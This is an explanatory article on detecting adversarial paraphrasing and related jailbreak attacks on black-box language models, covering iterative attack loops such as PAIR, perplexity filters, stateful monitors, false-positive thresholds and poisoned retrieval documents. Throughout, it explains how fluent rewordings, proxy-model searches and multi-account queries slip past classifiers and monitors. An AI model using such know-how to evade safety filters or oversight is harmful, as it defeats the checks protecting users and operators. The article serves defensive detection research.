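# Detecting adversarial paraphrasing attacks on black-box language models

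## What a paraphrasing attack is and what a defender can observe

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, take in a text called the prompt and write a reply. Companies also use them to grade essays, rank products or screen documents before a person reads them. Developers train these models to refuse some requests, such as those for instructions for making a weapon, and often add separate programs that block such requests before they reach the model or such answers before they reach the user.

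All of these decisions depend partly on wording. Two prompts that ask for the same thing can get different treatment, so a person can search for wording that gets the result they want. An adversarial paraphrase is a rewording that keeps a text's meaning and that someone chose because it changes the behaviour of a model, called the target model, in their favour. A benign paraphrase is a rewording made without regard to its effect on the model. Researchers need benign paraphrases as a control because a detector that flags every reworded text is useless.

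In *Adversarial Paraphrasing*, Cheng, Sadasivan and colleagues (2025) use the term differently, to mean rewording AI-written text so that tools for detecting AI writing classify it as human-written. That problem concerns who wrote a text, so it needs different detectors.

Some of the clearest evidence that wording affects refusals comes from harmless requests. In *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?*, Anonto, Al Nahiyan and Hassan (2025) generated five paraphrases of each of 2,000 prompts that look risky but are not, and looked for refusals that clashed with the model's acceptance of a near-equivalent prompt. Mistral 7B and Qwen 3 8B, two small downloadable models, each refused about 4.7% of the prompts. By the researchers' measure, 41% of Mistral's refusals were severe clashes, compared with 0.4% of Qwen's. The test for "same meaning" was fairly loose, so some of the clashes may reflect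 real differences between the requests. In tests of everyday questions reported in *Understanding AI Provider Recommendations in Local Service Markets* (2026), models never refused one phrasing that asked for a list, but refused phrasings about advice or trust 64 to 84% of the time when the subject was doctors or nursing homes.

### The attack loop

An attacker exploits this sensitivity by repeatedly rewording the text, submitting it, reading the result and keeping whatever worked. This search needs only black-box access, meaning the attacker can send inputs and see outputs but cannot see the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) or its internal activity.

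In an invented example, an online shop uses a language model to score product descriptions from 1 to 10 and puts those with high scores at the top of the page. A seller submits "Steel bottle, 750 ml. Keeps drinks cold for 12 hours." and gets a 6. The seller then asks a second language model for eight rewordings and submits them all. Most get a 5 or a 6, but "This 750 ml steel bottle keeps drinks cold for 12 hours" gets a 7. The seller gives the second model the eight versions with their scores and asks for eight more. A few rounds later, one version scores 9, although the bottle is the same and every claim in the description is still true.

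Part of that gain comes from selection alone. If the judge's scores for equivalent descriptions follow a bell curve, the best of 8 random wordings will score, on average, about 1.4 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 100 about 2.5. Twelve times as many queries add only 1.1 standard deviations, so the attacker benefits from using each round's scores to guide the next round's wordings.

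*Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (Chao, Robey and colleagues, 2023) introduced PAIR (Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement), which automates the loop to find jailbreaks, inputs that get a model to answer a request its developers trained or configured it to refuse. An attacking model writes a prompt, the target model answers, and a judging program checks whether the answer counts as a jailbreak. If it does not, the attacking model receives the prompt, the answer and the verdict, and tries again. PAIR succeeded on 48 of 100 test goals against GPT-4, with about 24 queries per success, and on none against Claude 2.

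Those models are long out of date, but the loop still works with a bigger query budget. In *Clustering-Based Stateful Defences Won't Prevent Iterative Jailbreaking*, Sabolić, Basani and colleagues (2026) ran a version of PAIR against a classifier they built from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. The attack could make up to 9,600 queries per goal, and each query revealed only whether the classifier had blocked it. The attack success rate, the share of attempted goals achieved within that budget, was 80%. The researchers counted a goal as achieved once the classifier let the prompt through, and did not check what a model would have answered.

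Neither result comes from paraphrasing alone. Sabolić and colleagues' attack searches for a passage to put before the harmful request and leaves the request unchanged. The original PAIR rewrites freely and doesn't check that the meaning stays the same. In Kaneko (2026), *Paraphrasing Adversarial Attack on LLM-as-a-Reviewer*, three annotators rated how closely rewritten texts matched the originals in meaning, on a scale from 0 to 2. PAIR's texts averaged 0.5 to 0.7, while ordinary paraphrases averaged 1.5 to 1.8. An attacker who must keep the meaning has fewer wordings to choose from, so PAIR's success rates may overstate what paraphrasing alone can do.

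Nearly all of these methods share this loop. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, find that most attacks that adapt to a defence use it, whether a search algorithm, a model in training or a person proposes the next attempt. The number of attempts varies widely. *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models* (2026) describes attacks of at most ten attempts, in which language models reworded true and false statements to change a lie-detecting classifier's verdict, receiving its feedback as they went.

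### Disguised requests and tuned texts

A defender's chances depend heavily on what the attacker is rewording. Some attackers reword a request that the model should refuse, to disguise it. The harmful meaning must then stay in the text, because the target model has to understand the request before it can fulfil it. Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026) build a defence on this observation in *DoubtProbe*. They argue that many jailbreaks keep the harmful goal and reorganise the information that expresses it, for instance by wrapping it in a role-play or spreading it across a piece of code. They count an attack as successful only if the prompt passes the defence and the response is harmful, so an attack fails if its disguise keeps the target model from understanding the request.

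So a disguised request always contains something a defender could detect, but detecting it can be hard, particularly if the defender checks prompts with a smaller, cheaper model than the one that answers them.

Asking for less is different from paraphrasing, and a detector should not confuse the two. Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, took 265 refused requests for usable material, such as instructions or code, and rewrote them as requests for an explanation of the same topic. The refusal disappeared in 263 cases. These rewrites are not paraphrases, because the person asking would get an explanation instead of a working procedure. A detector that assumes requests on similar topics have the same meaning will flag questions like these by mistake.

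The bottle description is a legitimate text that the seller tuned for its effect on the judge, and it contains no request that anyone should refuse. We can call this type "tuned text". Other examples are Kaneko's paper abstracts, reworded to get higher scores from automated reviewers, and the prompts in *LLM Whisperer* (2024), which look alike to people but can make a model that never named a brand always name it.

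A tuned text is adversarial only in how its wording was chosen. An honest seller might have written the same nine-point description on the first attempt, and no classifier can separate two identical strings. The defender therefore needs evidence from how the sender arrived at the text or how the model reacts to it. Even then, attackers can be hard to distinguish from honest people, many of whom revise a listing two or three times after a poor score and differ from the attacker mostly in the number of attempts.

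### Who can see what

The attacker always has black-box access, but the amount of information this provides varies. Nasr and colleagues distinguish attackers who receive the model's output scores from attackers who receive only the finished output. The most important scores here are token probabilities, which are the probabilities the model assigns to each word or word fragment as it generates text. The attackers in Sabolić and colleagues' experiments received less than either group, only a single yes or no per query.

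A provider, the firm that runs the model, can examine everything that happens inside it, but some defenders have only black-box access, as the attacker does. For example, a company that builds a shopping assistant on another firm's model reaches that model through an API, an interface for programs. Yin and colleagues design for this kind of defender, who has the incoming prompt and the results of their own analysis but cannot see the target model's internal activity.

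| | Attacker | Company building on another firm's model | Provider of the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts and responses | Their own | Those of its own users | Those of all its customers, for as long as it keeps them |
| Token probabilities | Only if the interface returns them | Only if the provider's API returns them | Yes |
| Internal activity | No | No | Yes |
| Account history | Their own | That of its own users | That of its customers, and of their end users if the customer identifies them |

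A company that runs an open-weight model on its own machines can observe what a provider can, at least for its own traffic.

Fewer language model providers now return token probabilities. According to *Measuring in-context algorithmic reasoning in language models against an exact Bayes-optimal reference* (2026), OpenAI was the only laboratory still returning them for its newest models in mid-2026, and only with reasoning switched off. Google had withdrawn them after Gemini 2.5, xAI's interface accepted the request but returned nothing, and Anthropic had never offered them. *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports that the providers still returning them have cut the number of alternative tokens they include. A company can still estimate how improbable a prompt is by running a small open-weight model over the text and using that model's probabilities. Attackers lose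 the same information, but the loss probably hurts them less, because they can make considerable progress with a single bit of information per query.

Each kind of defender sees only part of the account history. The provider handles traffic from many companies, but requests from a company's app arrive under the company's account. OpenAI's *Safety checks*, a page for developers, therefore recommends that companies attach a safety identifier to each request, a stable code for one end user that does not reveal who they are. The identifier is optional, but without it the provider cannot easily tell one persistent attacker apart from the app's other customers. Under OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, a whole organisation can lose access over suspicious activity if it sends no identifiers, while an organisation that sends them may lose access only for the user concerned. For customers with zero data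 retention, whose prompts the provider does not store, OpenAI adds checks on individual requests.

These checks screen for dangerous biology, chemistry and hacking. They would not flag a seller who rewrites a product description two hundred times to suit the judge, so the shop that runs the judge has to watch for such texts itself.

### Where an attack can leave a trace

The wording is the most accessible signal, since a defender needs no access beyond the text itself to check it. A search that selects paraphrases only for their success can produce odd phrasing, so a defender can measure how improbable the text is under a language model. But attackers now generate their candidates with language models, which write fluently by default, and attackers can discard any candidate that reads strangely.

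A guard classifier, a separate model used to decide whether to block prompts or responses, can try to detect a disguised request by recovering what the prompt is asking for. A tuned text contains no disguised request, so the classifier will correctly find nothing wrong with its meaning.

A defender can also reword the text again and compare the results. If the seller picked the bottle description because it scores unusually well, most new rewordings should score closer to 6 than to 9. The test also applies to disguised requests, because a disguise that depends on exact phrasing may fail when the request is reworded. The test requires extra queries, and an honest description that happened to score well would show the same drop.

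The defender can also observe the model's response. Even when a prompt hides its purpose well, a harmful answer usually has to state the harmful content plainly enough for the attacker to use it. Refusals are also informative if the defender knows where they came from. Jordan recorded blocks by the providers' classifiers separately from the models' own refusals, because nothing the user says next can reverse a classifier's block. For a tuned text, the response may be only a high score and any comments from the judge.

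Finally, a defender can observe the history of queries. Trying many versions of one text produces a run of similar inputs, each of which may look harmless alone. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) point out in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* that standard monitors miss this pattern because they score one conversation at a time. A stateful monitor stores earlier queries and evaluates new ones together with them. When Sabolić and colleagues added one to their classifier, PAIR's success rate fell from 80% to 9%, though that was before they adapted the attack to the monitor. The monitor has to compare queries by meaning, since the attacker can change every word, and it has to cover all users, since the attacker can open many accounts. Ordinary users also send similar requests, so a cluster of near-duplicates doesn't prove an attack. The target's query history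 also may not show the search. Kaneko found that paraphrases tuned against one automated reviewer also raised the scores that other reviewers gave, so an attacker can run the whole search on a different model and send the target only the best result.

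## Building a test set and setting the alarm threshold

Most detectors give each input a score, with higher scores for inputs that look more like attacks. The defender picks a threshold and flags every input that scores above it. The detection rate is the share of attacks that are flagged, and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless inputs that are flagged. Lowering the threshold tends to raise both, so a defender can usually catch more attacks by accepting more false alarms.

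A detection rate means little without the corresponding false-positive rate. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) compares two classifiers for prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material a model reads. Deepset's classifier detected 99.8% of attacks but also flagged 82.4% of harmless inputs, so it would block most of a service's ordinary traffic. ProtectAI's flagged only 4.2% of harmless inputs, but it missed every harmful request and 92% of the instructions hidden in outside material.

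The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the detection rate against the false-positive rate at every possible threshold. The area under the curve, or AUROC, equals the chance that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless input. Random guessing gives 0.5, and a detector that scores every attack above every harmless input gets 1.

AUROC is convenient because it needs no threshold, but it averages over all false-positive rates, including ones that no service would accept. *Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) tested four detectors that read a model's internal activity, using four open-weight models and twelve families of jailbreaks. One detector, MTK, had an average AUROC of 0.96 on Llama 3, but at a false-positive rate of about 1% it detected only 17% of attacks. On Llama 2, it had an AUROC of 0.92 for a set of 37 persuasive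 paraphrases but caught only 9 of them at a false-positive rate of about 5%. The paraphrases generally scored higher than most harmless prompts, but most fell below the threshold that the highest-scoring 5% of harmless prompts exceeded.

Some researchers measure only the useful part of the ROC curve, where the false-positive rate is low. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) uses the area under the curve up to a false-positive rate of 10%, rescaled so that guessing still gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. A defender with a fixed limit on false alarms can measure the detection rate at that limit.

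### Why the false-positive rate has to be so low

Suppose a service receives 1,000,000 prompts a day and 100 of them are attacks. A detector with a 90% detection rate catches 90. If its false-positive rate is 1%, it also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless prompts, so fewer than 1% of the prompts it flags are attacks.

| False-positive rate | Detection rate | True alarms a day | False alarms a day | Share of alarms that are right |
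|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90% | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 90% | 90 | about 1,000 | 8% |
| 0.01% | 90% | 90 | about 100 | 47% |
| 0.01% | 30% | 30 | about 100 | 23% |

At 0.01%, a small team could read every alarm, and nearly half would be real attacks. The last row is a more realistic version of the same improvement, because a stricter threshold usually catches fewer attacks. Its alarms are still correct about 26 times as often as those in the first row.

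Accuracy, the share of all inputs that a detector classifies correctly, hides this problem. The detector in the first row is 99.0% accurate, while a program that never flags anything is 99.99% accurate.

The share of alarms that are correct depends on how common attacks are in the traffic, as well as on the detector. *Who Wrote This?* (Schnell, 2026) describes a detector for AI-written essays that catches 95% of them and wrongly flags 5% of human ones. If half the essays are AI-written, 95% of its flags are correct, but if only 1% are AI-written, 16% of its flags are correct. Many test sets are about half attacks, so the share of correct alarms on such a set is almost no help in predicting the share on a service where attacks are rare.

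The acceptable false positive rate depends on what happens after an alarm. If an alarm only sends the prompt to a slower, more careful check, 1% may be acceptable. If it suspends an account, even 0.01% may be too high, since with a million legitimate prompts a day it would mean about 100 wrongful suspensions daily.

Verifying a low false-positive rate also takes many prompts. To be 95% confident that the rate is below 0.01%, a defender needs about 30,000 independent harmless prompts with no false alarms. Tehabsim and colleagues measured false positives on 500 prompts from each of two collections of real user traffic, so a 1% rate in either collection is five prompts.

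### What the test set must contain

The test set needs attacks to measure the detection rate and ordinary traffic to measure the false-positive rate. It also needs benign paraphrases. The defender makes these by rewording source texts with the same model and instructions the attacker uses, then choosing among the results at random.

Without benign paraphrases in the test set, we can't tell whether a detector is recognizing attacks or only machine rewriting. Attackers usually reword prompts with a language model, while people type many ordinary prompts themselves, so a detector that flags 90% of attacks and 1% of ordinary prompts could be doing either. If it also flags 85% of benign paraphrases, it is probably detecting machine rewriting, and it will wrongly flag many people who use a chatbot to tidy up their writing.

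Detectors do pick up this kind of shortcut. *CrackedPDFs* (2026), a test of hidden instructions in PDF files, trained a simple classifier on word frequencies. The classifier scored perfectly on files it had not seen, but the words it relied on most included leftovers from how the files were built. The paper also paired 973 attacked files with 973 closely matched harmless ones. Its main detector scored the attacked file higher in every pair, but classified only 95.9% of the files correctly with a fixed threshold.

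*Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* (2026) traces such shortcuts to training data that lacks harmless examples resembling attacks, so models are not penalised for rejecting them. The effect on finished products can be large. In *BELLS-O* (2026), every specialised jailbreak detector had an average false-positive rate above 25% on harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak. Lakera Guard had the highest rate, flagging 81.9% of these requests while detecting 95.3% of jailbreaks.

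The choice of a fair control depends on the attack. For the bottle description, the defender can ask a model for eight rewordings, submit them all to the judge, and use the highest-scoring one as the attack and a random one as the control. The two texts then differ only in how the defender selected them, and the detector has to pick up that difference.

When an attack disguises a harmful request, random rewordings of that request should not count toward the false-positive rate, because they are still harmful and a detector should flag them. The false-positive rate should come from harmless prompts reworded in the same way. Random rewordings of the harmful request are still useful, because comparing how often the detector flags them and the attacks shows how much the attacker's search reduces detection.

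Some existing test sets supply part of what is needed. *PIDS-Bench* (2026) used GPT-4o mini to produce one to three rewrites of each harmless prompt it took from public collections, with instructions to keep the meaning. Defenders should also keep the originals, because they need to compare them with the rewrites to see whether rewriting raises the score. *Truth over Tricks* (2025), which concerns misinformation, rewrites both true and false items so that rewriting alone doesn't reveal which are false.

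The attacks also need checking, because many prompts in public jailbreak collections may achieve nothing, and catching those is of little use. When Tehabsim and colleagues read 40 responses that an automated judge had marked as harmful, only 3 met a stricter standard, which required harm that someone could act on. They also found that all the prompts in one attack family shared a single underlying request, so they built a new set of 850 different requests. Paraphrases of the same text are not independent tests, so the defender should keep all versions of a text together when dividing the data between training, threshold-setting and testing.

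### Setting the threshold on real traffic

Setting the threshold requires only harmless inputs. With 10,000 of them and a maximum false-positive rate of 1%, the defender scores them all and sets the threshold just below the 100th-highest score. The defender then measures both rates on separate data, because a threshold fits the inputs used to set it better than it fits new ones.

This works only if the harmless inputs resemble the traffic that the detector will see. Tehabsim and colleagues set thresholds for a 5% false-positive rate using 200 prompts from Dolly, a tidy collection of written instructions. With those thresholds, MTK flagged between 11.6% and 27.2% of prompts from real chatbot users, depending on the model. A simple perplexity detector, which needs only the text, also exceeded the 5% target on all four models, flagging 12 to 17%.

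When the researchers reset the threshold using real prompts, MTK's average detection rate on Llama 2 fell from 96.5% to 57%. Much of the original rate came from a threshold that was too low for real traffic.

The average also hides large differences between kinds of attack. On Llama 2, MTK's detection rate at the corrected threshold ranged from 3% for requests translated into Zulu to 96% for jailbreaks collected from the internet. The detection rate for paraphrases alone is therefore more useful to a defender worried about paraphrasing. All of these rates are probably optimistic, because the tests used published attacks whose creators had not adapted them to the detectors.

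### The limit on judging a single prompt

How often attackers and honest users send identical texts sets a limit on any detector that judges one prompt at a time.

Suppose we knew, for every possible text x, the probability A(x) that an attack is exactly that text and the probability H(x) that a harmless prompt is. The total variation distance, or TV, adds up the differences over all texts and halves the result:

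TV = ½ Σ |A(x) − H(x)|

The total variation distance (TV) between the distributions of attacks and harmless prompts is 0 if the two are identical and 1 if no text can come from both. It is also the largest gap any rule can achieve between its detection rate and false-positive rate. The rule that achieves it flags every text that is more probable under the attack distribution than under the harmless one.

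Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, used this fact to derive a limit on AUROC:

AUROC ≤ ½ + TV − TV²/2

At any threshold, the detection rate is at most the false-positive rate plus TV, and it can't exceed 1. The ROC curve stays on or under a line that starts at a height of TV and rises to 1 at a false-positive rate of 1 − TV. Above that line is a right-angled triangle with two sides of length 1 − TV. Its area is (1 − TV)²/2, and subtracting that from 1 gives the formula.

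With TV = 0.2, AUROC is at most 0.5 + 0.2 − 0.02 = 0.68. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the detection rate is at most 21%, and a detector can get near that only if about a fifth of attacks are texts that honest users almost never write. Usually the evidence is less concentrated. If the best possible scores for attacks and harmless prompts follow normal distributions of equal width, a TV of 0.2 gives an AUROC of 0.64 and a detection rate of about 3%.

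Sadasivan and colleagues published the bound for detecting AI-written text, where the two distributions are human and machine writing. But the proof uses only the definition of TV, so the bound holds for any two distributions, as they point out, including attacks and harmless prompts.

Rewording a prompt or running the target model on it can't raise this limit, because anything the defender learns that way comes from the same prompt. These methods can still help a great deal, since real detectors often fall well short of the limit.

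For disguised requests, the limit may allow accurate detection, because honest users rarely ask for weapon instructions in any wording, so TV could be close to 1. TV may be small for tuned texts, which honest people could also have written.

Nobody can calculate TV for real prompts because there are too many possible texts, but a good test result implies a minimum. If a detector truly catches 90% of attacks at a false-positive rate of 1%, TV is at least 0.89 for those attacks and that traffic. Attackers can then reduce TV by choosing paraphrases that look more like ordinary prompts.

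### Why several queries can carry more evidence

A defender who sees several inputs from one sender can detect attacks more accurately. Suppose attacks and harmless prompts differ only in one feature, such as an unusual sentence structure, which appears in 60% of attacks and 40% of harmless prompts. The total variation distance (TV) is then 0.2, and flagging every prompt with the feature catches 60% of attacks at a false-positive rate of 40%.

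Suppose each sender submits 25 independent prompts, and the defender flags senders who use the feature in more than half of them. This catches 85% of attackers and wrongly flags 15% of honest users. With 101 prompts each, the figures are 98% and 2%.

*On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues, 2023) shows that this holds generally. If the samples are independent and the two distributions differ at all, the TV between sets of samples approaches 1 as the sets grow. The number of samples needed grows roughly with 1/TV², so halving the TV between the two distributions roughly quadruples the number needed. In one of the paper's experiments, giving a simple classifier two texts from the same source instead of one raised its AUROC from 0.73 to 0.97.

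Attack queries are not independent, however. An attacker who submits a hundred rewordings of one text, each based on the last, may repeat the same features, so the hundredth query adds little information to the first. Chakraborty and colleagues find that more samples are needed when they are dependent, and Sadasivan and colleagues object that independent samples are often unavailable in practice. In attack detection, though, a long run of similar queries is itself a sign of an attack.

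The chance of a false alarm also grows with the number of queries. If a detector wrongly flags 1% of prompts, independently of one another, an honest user who sends 100 has a 63% chance of at least one flag. A monitor that groups queries should therefore have its false-positive rate measured per user or per group.

### Catch rates in a misuse-monitoring benchmark

*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) measures false positives per conversation. The benchmark contains about 6,200 transcripts of AI agents, which are language models that carry out tasks with tools such as email and web search. In some transcripts, a user splits a harmful goal into innocent-looking requests, and in others a tool returns a hidden malicious instruction. Splitting a request poses a similar problem to adversarial paraphrasing because the harm is hard to see in any single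 message, though neither attack is a paraphrase.

The researchers tested 17 monitor configurations, most of which ask a language model to rate suspicion from 1 to 10 as the conversation proceeds. They report the detection rate at a false-positive rate of at most 10%. They avoid F1, a common measure that combines the detection rate with the share of alarms that are correct, because it depends on how many attacks the test set contains.

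A monitor using Google's Gemma 4 to judge the intent of the whole conversation caught 96% of the split-up requests within the 10% budget. On the hidden instructions, its AUROC was 0.52, barely better than guessing, and every threshold that flagged anything had a false-positive rate of at least 63%. A version that read the same conversation but judged the agent's latest action caught 94% of the split-up requests and 99.7% of the hidden instructions.

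The hidden-instruction test includes a control much like benign paraphrases. Its harmless transcripts also contain the malicious instruction, but the agent ignores it. A monitor that responds to suspicious text will flag both the harmful and the harmless transcripts, so it has to examine what the agent did to tell them apart.

A false-alarm budget of 10% is very loose. In a service with a million conversations a day and 100 attacks, a monitor that used the whole budget and caught 96% of the attacks would produce 96 true alarms and 99,990 false ones. Yet when Pramod and colleagues tightened the budget to 2%, five of the six main combinations of monitor and attack type on Gemma 4 had no usable threshold.

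The cause was tied scores. If a monitor gives 5% of harmless conversations the highest possible score, any threshold that catches an attack also flags that 5%. Claude Haiku 4.5 had an AUROC of about 0.95 on the split-up requests, but it gave whole-number scores, so it had no useful threshold between 9 and 10. A threshold of 9 flagged about 14% of harmless conversations, while a threshold of 10 flagged none but caught only 55% of attacks. Averaging several ratings, as the researchers did for the models they ran themselves, gives finer-grained scores but can't separate conversations that get the top score every time.

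On most models, monitors that judged the agent's actions also flagged 28 to 48% of transcripts in which the agent refused at the first harmful step. Pramod and colleagues count these alarms as false positives because no harm followed. A defender looking for paraphrasing attacks might want some of them, since most attempts in an attacker's search fail. The defender should decide how to count these alarms before setting the threshold.

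## Measuring how unusual the wording is

The cheapest check on a prompt is to measure how improbable its wording is. The defender runs a small open-weight model over the prompt and reads off the probability of each token (a word or word fragment), given the text before it. Perplexity combines those probabilities into one number. For a text of n tokens with probabilities p₁ to pₙ, the formula is

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) Σ ln pᵢ)

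This is the same as multiplying the probabilities together, dividing 1 by the product and taking the nth root.

Suppose a text has four tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25. Their product is 1/64, so the perplexity is the fourth root of 64, or about 2.8. A text in which every token had a 1 in 2.8 chance would have the same perplexity. If the last token has a probability of 0.001 instead, the perplexity rises to about 11.

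A few strange tokens affect perplexity less in a longer text because the formula averages over all tokens. Adding 20 nonsense tokens, each with a probability of 1 in 10,000, to a 180-token prompt with a perplexity of 20 raises the perplexity of the whole prompt only to about 37, which many harmless prompts exceed. A sliding-window filter avoids this by computing the perplexity of every run of, say, 10 consecutive tokens and keeping the highest value, which is about 10,000 in this example. However, a harmless prompt can then be flagged for a single odd stretch, such as a web address, and longer prompts are more likely to contain one. *Token-Level Adversarial Prompt Detection Based on Perplexity Measures and Contextual Information* marks individual improbable tokens, taking their neighbours into account.

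The score also depends on the model that computes it. *Luminol-AIDetect* (2026), a detector of AI-written text, normally uses GPT-Neo. Replacing GPT-Neo with GPT-2, an older and smaller model that many perplexity filters use, raised the false-positive rate by about 6 percentage points and made the probability estimates for languages other than English less stable. A defender who changes the scoring model therefore has to set the threshold again. *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (2024) argues that perplexities from different language models are not comparable and are hard to interpret, so it uses n-gram perplexity, which is computed from counts of short word sequences.

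### Why the filter worked in 2023

Perplexity filters became popular as a response to greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), an attack that appeared in 2023. GCG adds a string of about 20 tokens to a harmful request and keeps swapping tokens, guided by the internal calculations of an open-weight model, until the model complies. The basic search doesn't favour readable text, so the string is usually nonsense. The same string often works on other models, including ones the attacker can only query.

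*Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity* (Alon and Kamfonas, 2023) generated about 1,400 GCG prompts and scored them with GPT-2. Nearly 90% had a perplexity above 1,000. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (Jain, Schwarzschild et al., 2023) tested two perplexity filters on five small models, one scoring the whole prompt and the other scoring 10-token windows. Each caught almost every GCG prompt.

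Jain and colleagues set their threshold at the highest perplexity in a collection of plainly worded harmful requests, so all of those requests passed by design. The filter was meant to detect the suffix and did not check whether the request itself was harmful.

False alarms were a problem even then. Jain and colleagues' whole-prompt filter flagged about 6% of ordinary instructions on average and the windowed filter about 9%, with a worst case of 16% on one model. Alon and Kamfonas found harmless prompts that scored ten times higher than the attacks. Many were very short, and code, mathematics, misspellings and languages other than English also produced high scores. *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (2024) reports that GPT-2 assigns "This film is good" a perplexity of 137, but adding one letter to make "This film is goodd" raises it to 1,045. That exceeds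 the threshold of roughly 1,000 that worked best for Alon and Kamfonas.

They dealt with the false alarms by training a classifier on perplexity and length together, since GCG prompts are long and the worst harmless ones are short. On test data it caught 355 of 359 GCG prompts, but it missed all 23 jailbreaks that people had written by hand, because those read like ordinary prose.

### Why a paraphrase removes the signal

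Most attackers reword text with language models, which mostly generate tokens to which they assign a high probability. Models trained on similar text tend to assign high probabilities to the same tokens, so one model's writing usually has a low perplexity under another. This is true even if the attacker doesn't know that the defender has a filter. In the steel bottle example, the descriptions that scored 6 and 9 are both ordinary product copy, and a perplexity filter would pass them both.

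An attack can even have lower perplexity than an honest prompt. Honest users make typing errors, leave sentences unfinished and paste in code, all of which raise perplexity, while a machine-written attack is tidy.

In *Breaking the Assumptions* (August 2026), Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy tested this by running six defences on six open-weight models of 14 to 35 billion parameters. They used 100 jailbreak prompts from more than 40 public sources, including Reddit, GitHub and Discord, along with some prompts of their own, and collected 13,800 records. Before looking at the results, they wrote down what each defence assumes about attacks and what the data should look like if that assumption is false. Perplexity filtering assumes that attacks are less probable than normal text, and they predicted that if this were false, the filter would detect almost no attacks at any threshold.

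The perplexity detector, run with a 10-token window and five thresholds, flagged none of 3,000 records, 346 of which were successful jailbreaks. Pratap and colleagues report that the attacks' perplexity was at or below the range for harmless prompts, so a threshold low enough to catch them would also reject most harmless prompts.

The 3,000 records contain only 100 different prompts, each counted for six models and five thresholds. Zero detections in 100 independent prompts would be compatible with a true detection rate of up to about 3%. The filter would still perform poorly at that rate, but zero detections in 100 prompts is weaker evidence against it than zero in 3,000.

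Some of the audit's other numbers are hard to interpret. With no defence, IBM's Granite 4.1 complied with 56 single-turn prompts and Microsoft's Phi-4 with 24, while the other four models refused every one. With the perplexity filter on, Phi-4's compliance rate fell to 11%, while the rate for Google's Gemma 4 rose from 0 to 5%. A filter that only blocks prompts can't make a model comply more often, so at least some of this change is variation between runs. The paper also mentions that a "token-ratio heuristic" filtered 803 records although no score crossed the threshold, but doesn't explain how this is consistent with the detector never firing.

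Many of the prompts also wrap a request in a role-play story or invented persona, and relatively few are close paraphrases. The result is still relevant to paraphrases because it shows that fluent jailbreaks pass a perplexity filter, and paraphrases are fluent too. None of the prompts had been adapted to the defences, so an attacker who knew about the filter could only do better.

### Fluent adversarial documents

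Attacks on retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) provide more evidence. A RAG system searches a collection of documents and adds the most relevant ones to the model's prompt. An attacker who can add a document to the collection, for example by editing a public wiki, can try to change the model's answers. Like tuned texts, these planted documents contain no request that the model could refuse, and often have wording found by searching over alternatives.

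*Beyond Explicit Refusals* (Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) describes documents that make a system give noncommittal answers that sound helpful. A language model drafts and revises each document, guided by a score for how uninformative the system's answer was. The researchers used Llama 2 7B to compare the perplexity of 236 to 275 adversarial documents per dataset with that of nearly 500 ordinary ones.

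| Dataset | Mean perplexity, ordinary documents | Mean perplexity, adversarial documents | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions (general knowledge) | 29.0 | 12.2 | 0.548 |
| HotpotQA (questions needing several facts) | 13.3 | 13.1 | 0.760 |
| FiQA (finance) | 20.1 | 11.4 | 0.197 |

An AUROC of 0.548 is close to chance. The 0.197 on FiQA means that a randomly chosen adversarial document had higher perplexity than a randomly chosen ordinary one only about 20% of the time. Perplexity separates the two groups fairly well there, but in the opposite direction from what the filter assumes. If the defender flagged low perplexity instead of high, the AUROC would be 0.803.

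Reversing the rule would do little to solve the problem, because the defender would have to know in advance which direction applies to their own documents. On HotpotQA, reversing it would turn 0.760 into 0.240. Zhang and colleagues also point out that on FiQA the reversed rule would penalise the most reliable legitimate passages. Even on HotpotQA, where the filter's assumption holds, they found that any threshold strict enough to catch the attacks would also flag many legitimate documents. The mean perplexities of attacks and legitimate documents are almost equal there, although the attacks usually score higher, probably because a few legitimate documents with very high perplexity raise their average.

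On Natural Questions, the adversarial documents cluster around 12, with a standard deviation of 2.1, compared with 101 for ordinary documents. A detector could look for that narrow band, but a benign paraphrase by the same language model would probably fall in it too. Zhang and colleagues compared their attacks only with ordinary passages, so their AUROCs don't separate the effect of the attack from that of machine writing.

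The attack in *SilentRetrieval* (2026) is closer to paraphrasing because it is designed to preserve the meaning of the passages it changes. It also checks the fluency of its candidates before accepting them. A separate perplexity check with a threshold of 50 caught 8.7% of its passages, and two detectors that use learned features caught 32 to 34%. The same defences caught 67 to 94% of passages from an older attack. *MIRAGE* (2025) and *RAGPart & RAGMask* (2025) likewise found that perplexity checks catch documents that an attacker built token by token but miss the readable ones.

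People don't necessarily do better. *Reverse Engineering Human Preferences with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trained a model to write introductory instructions that led a second model to produce answers an automated judge scored highly. Sixteen annotators who knew about the possible attacks marked 14% of these answers as manipulated, compared with 12% of untouched answers. They caught at least 95% of the answers when other attacks had inserted stock phrases.

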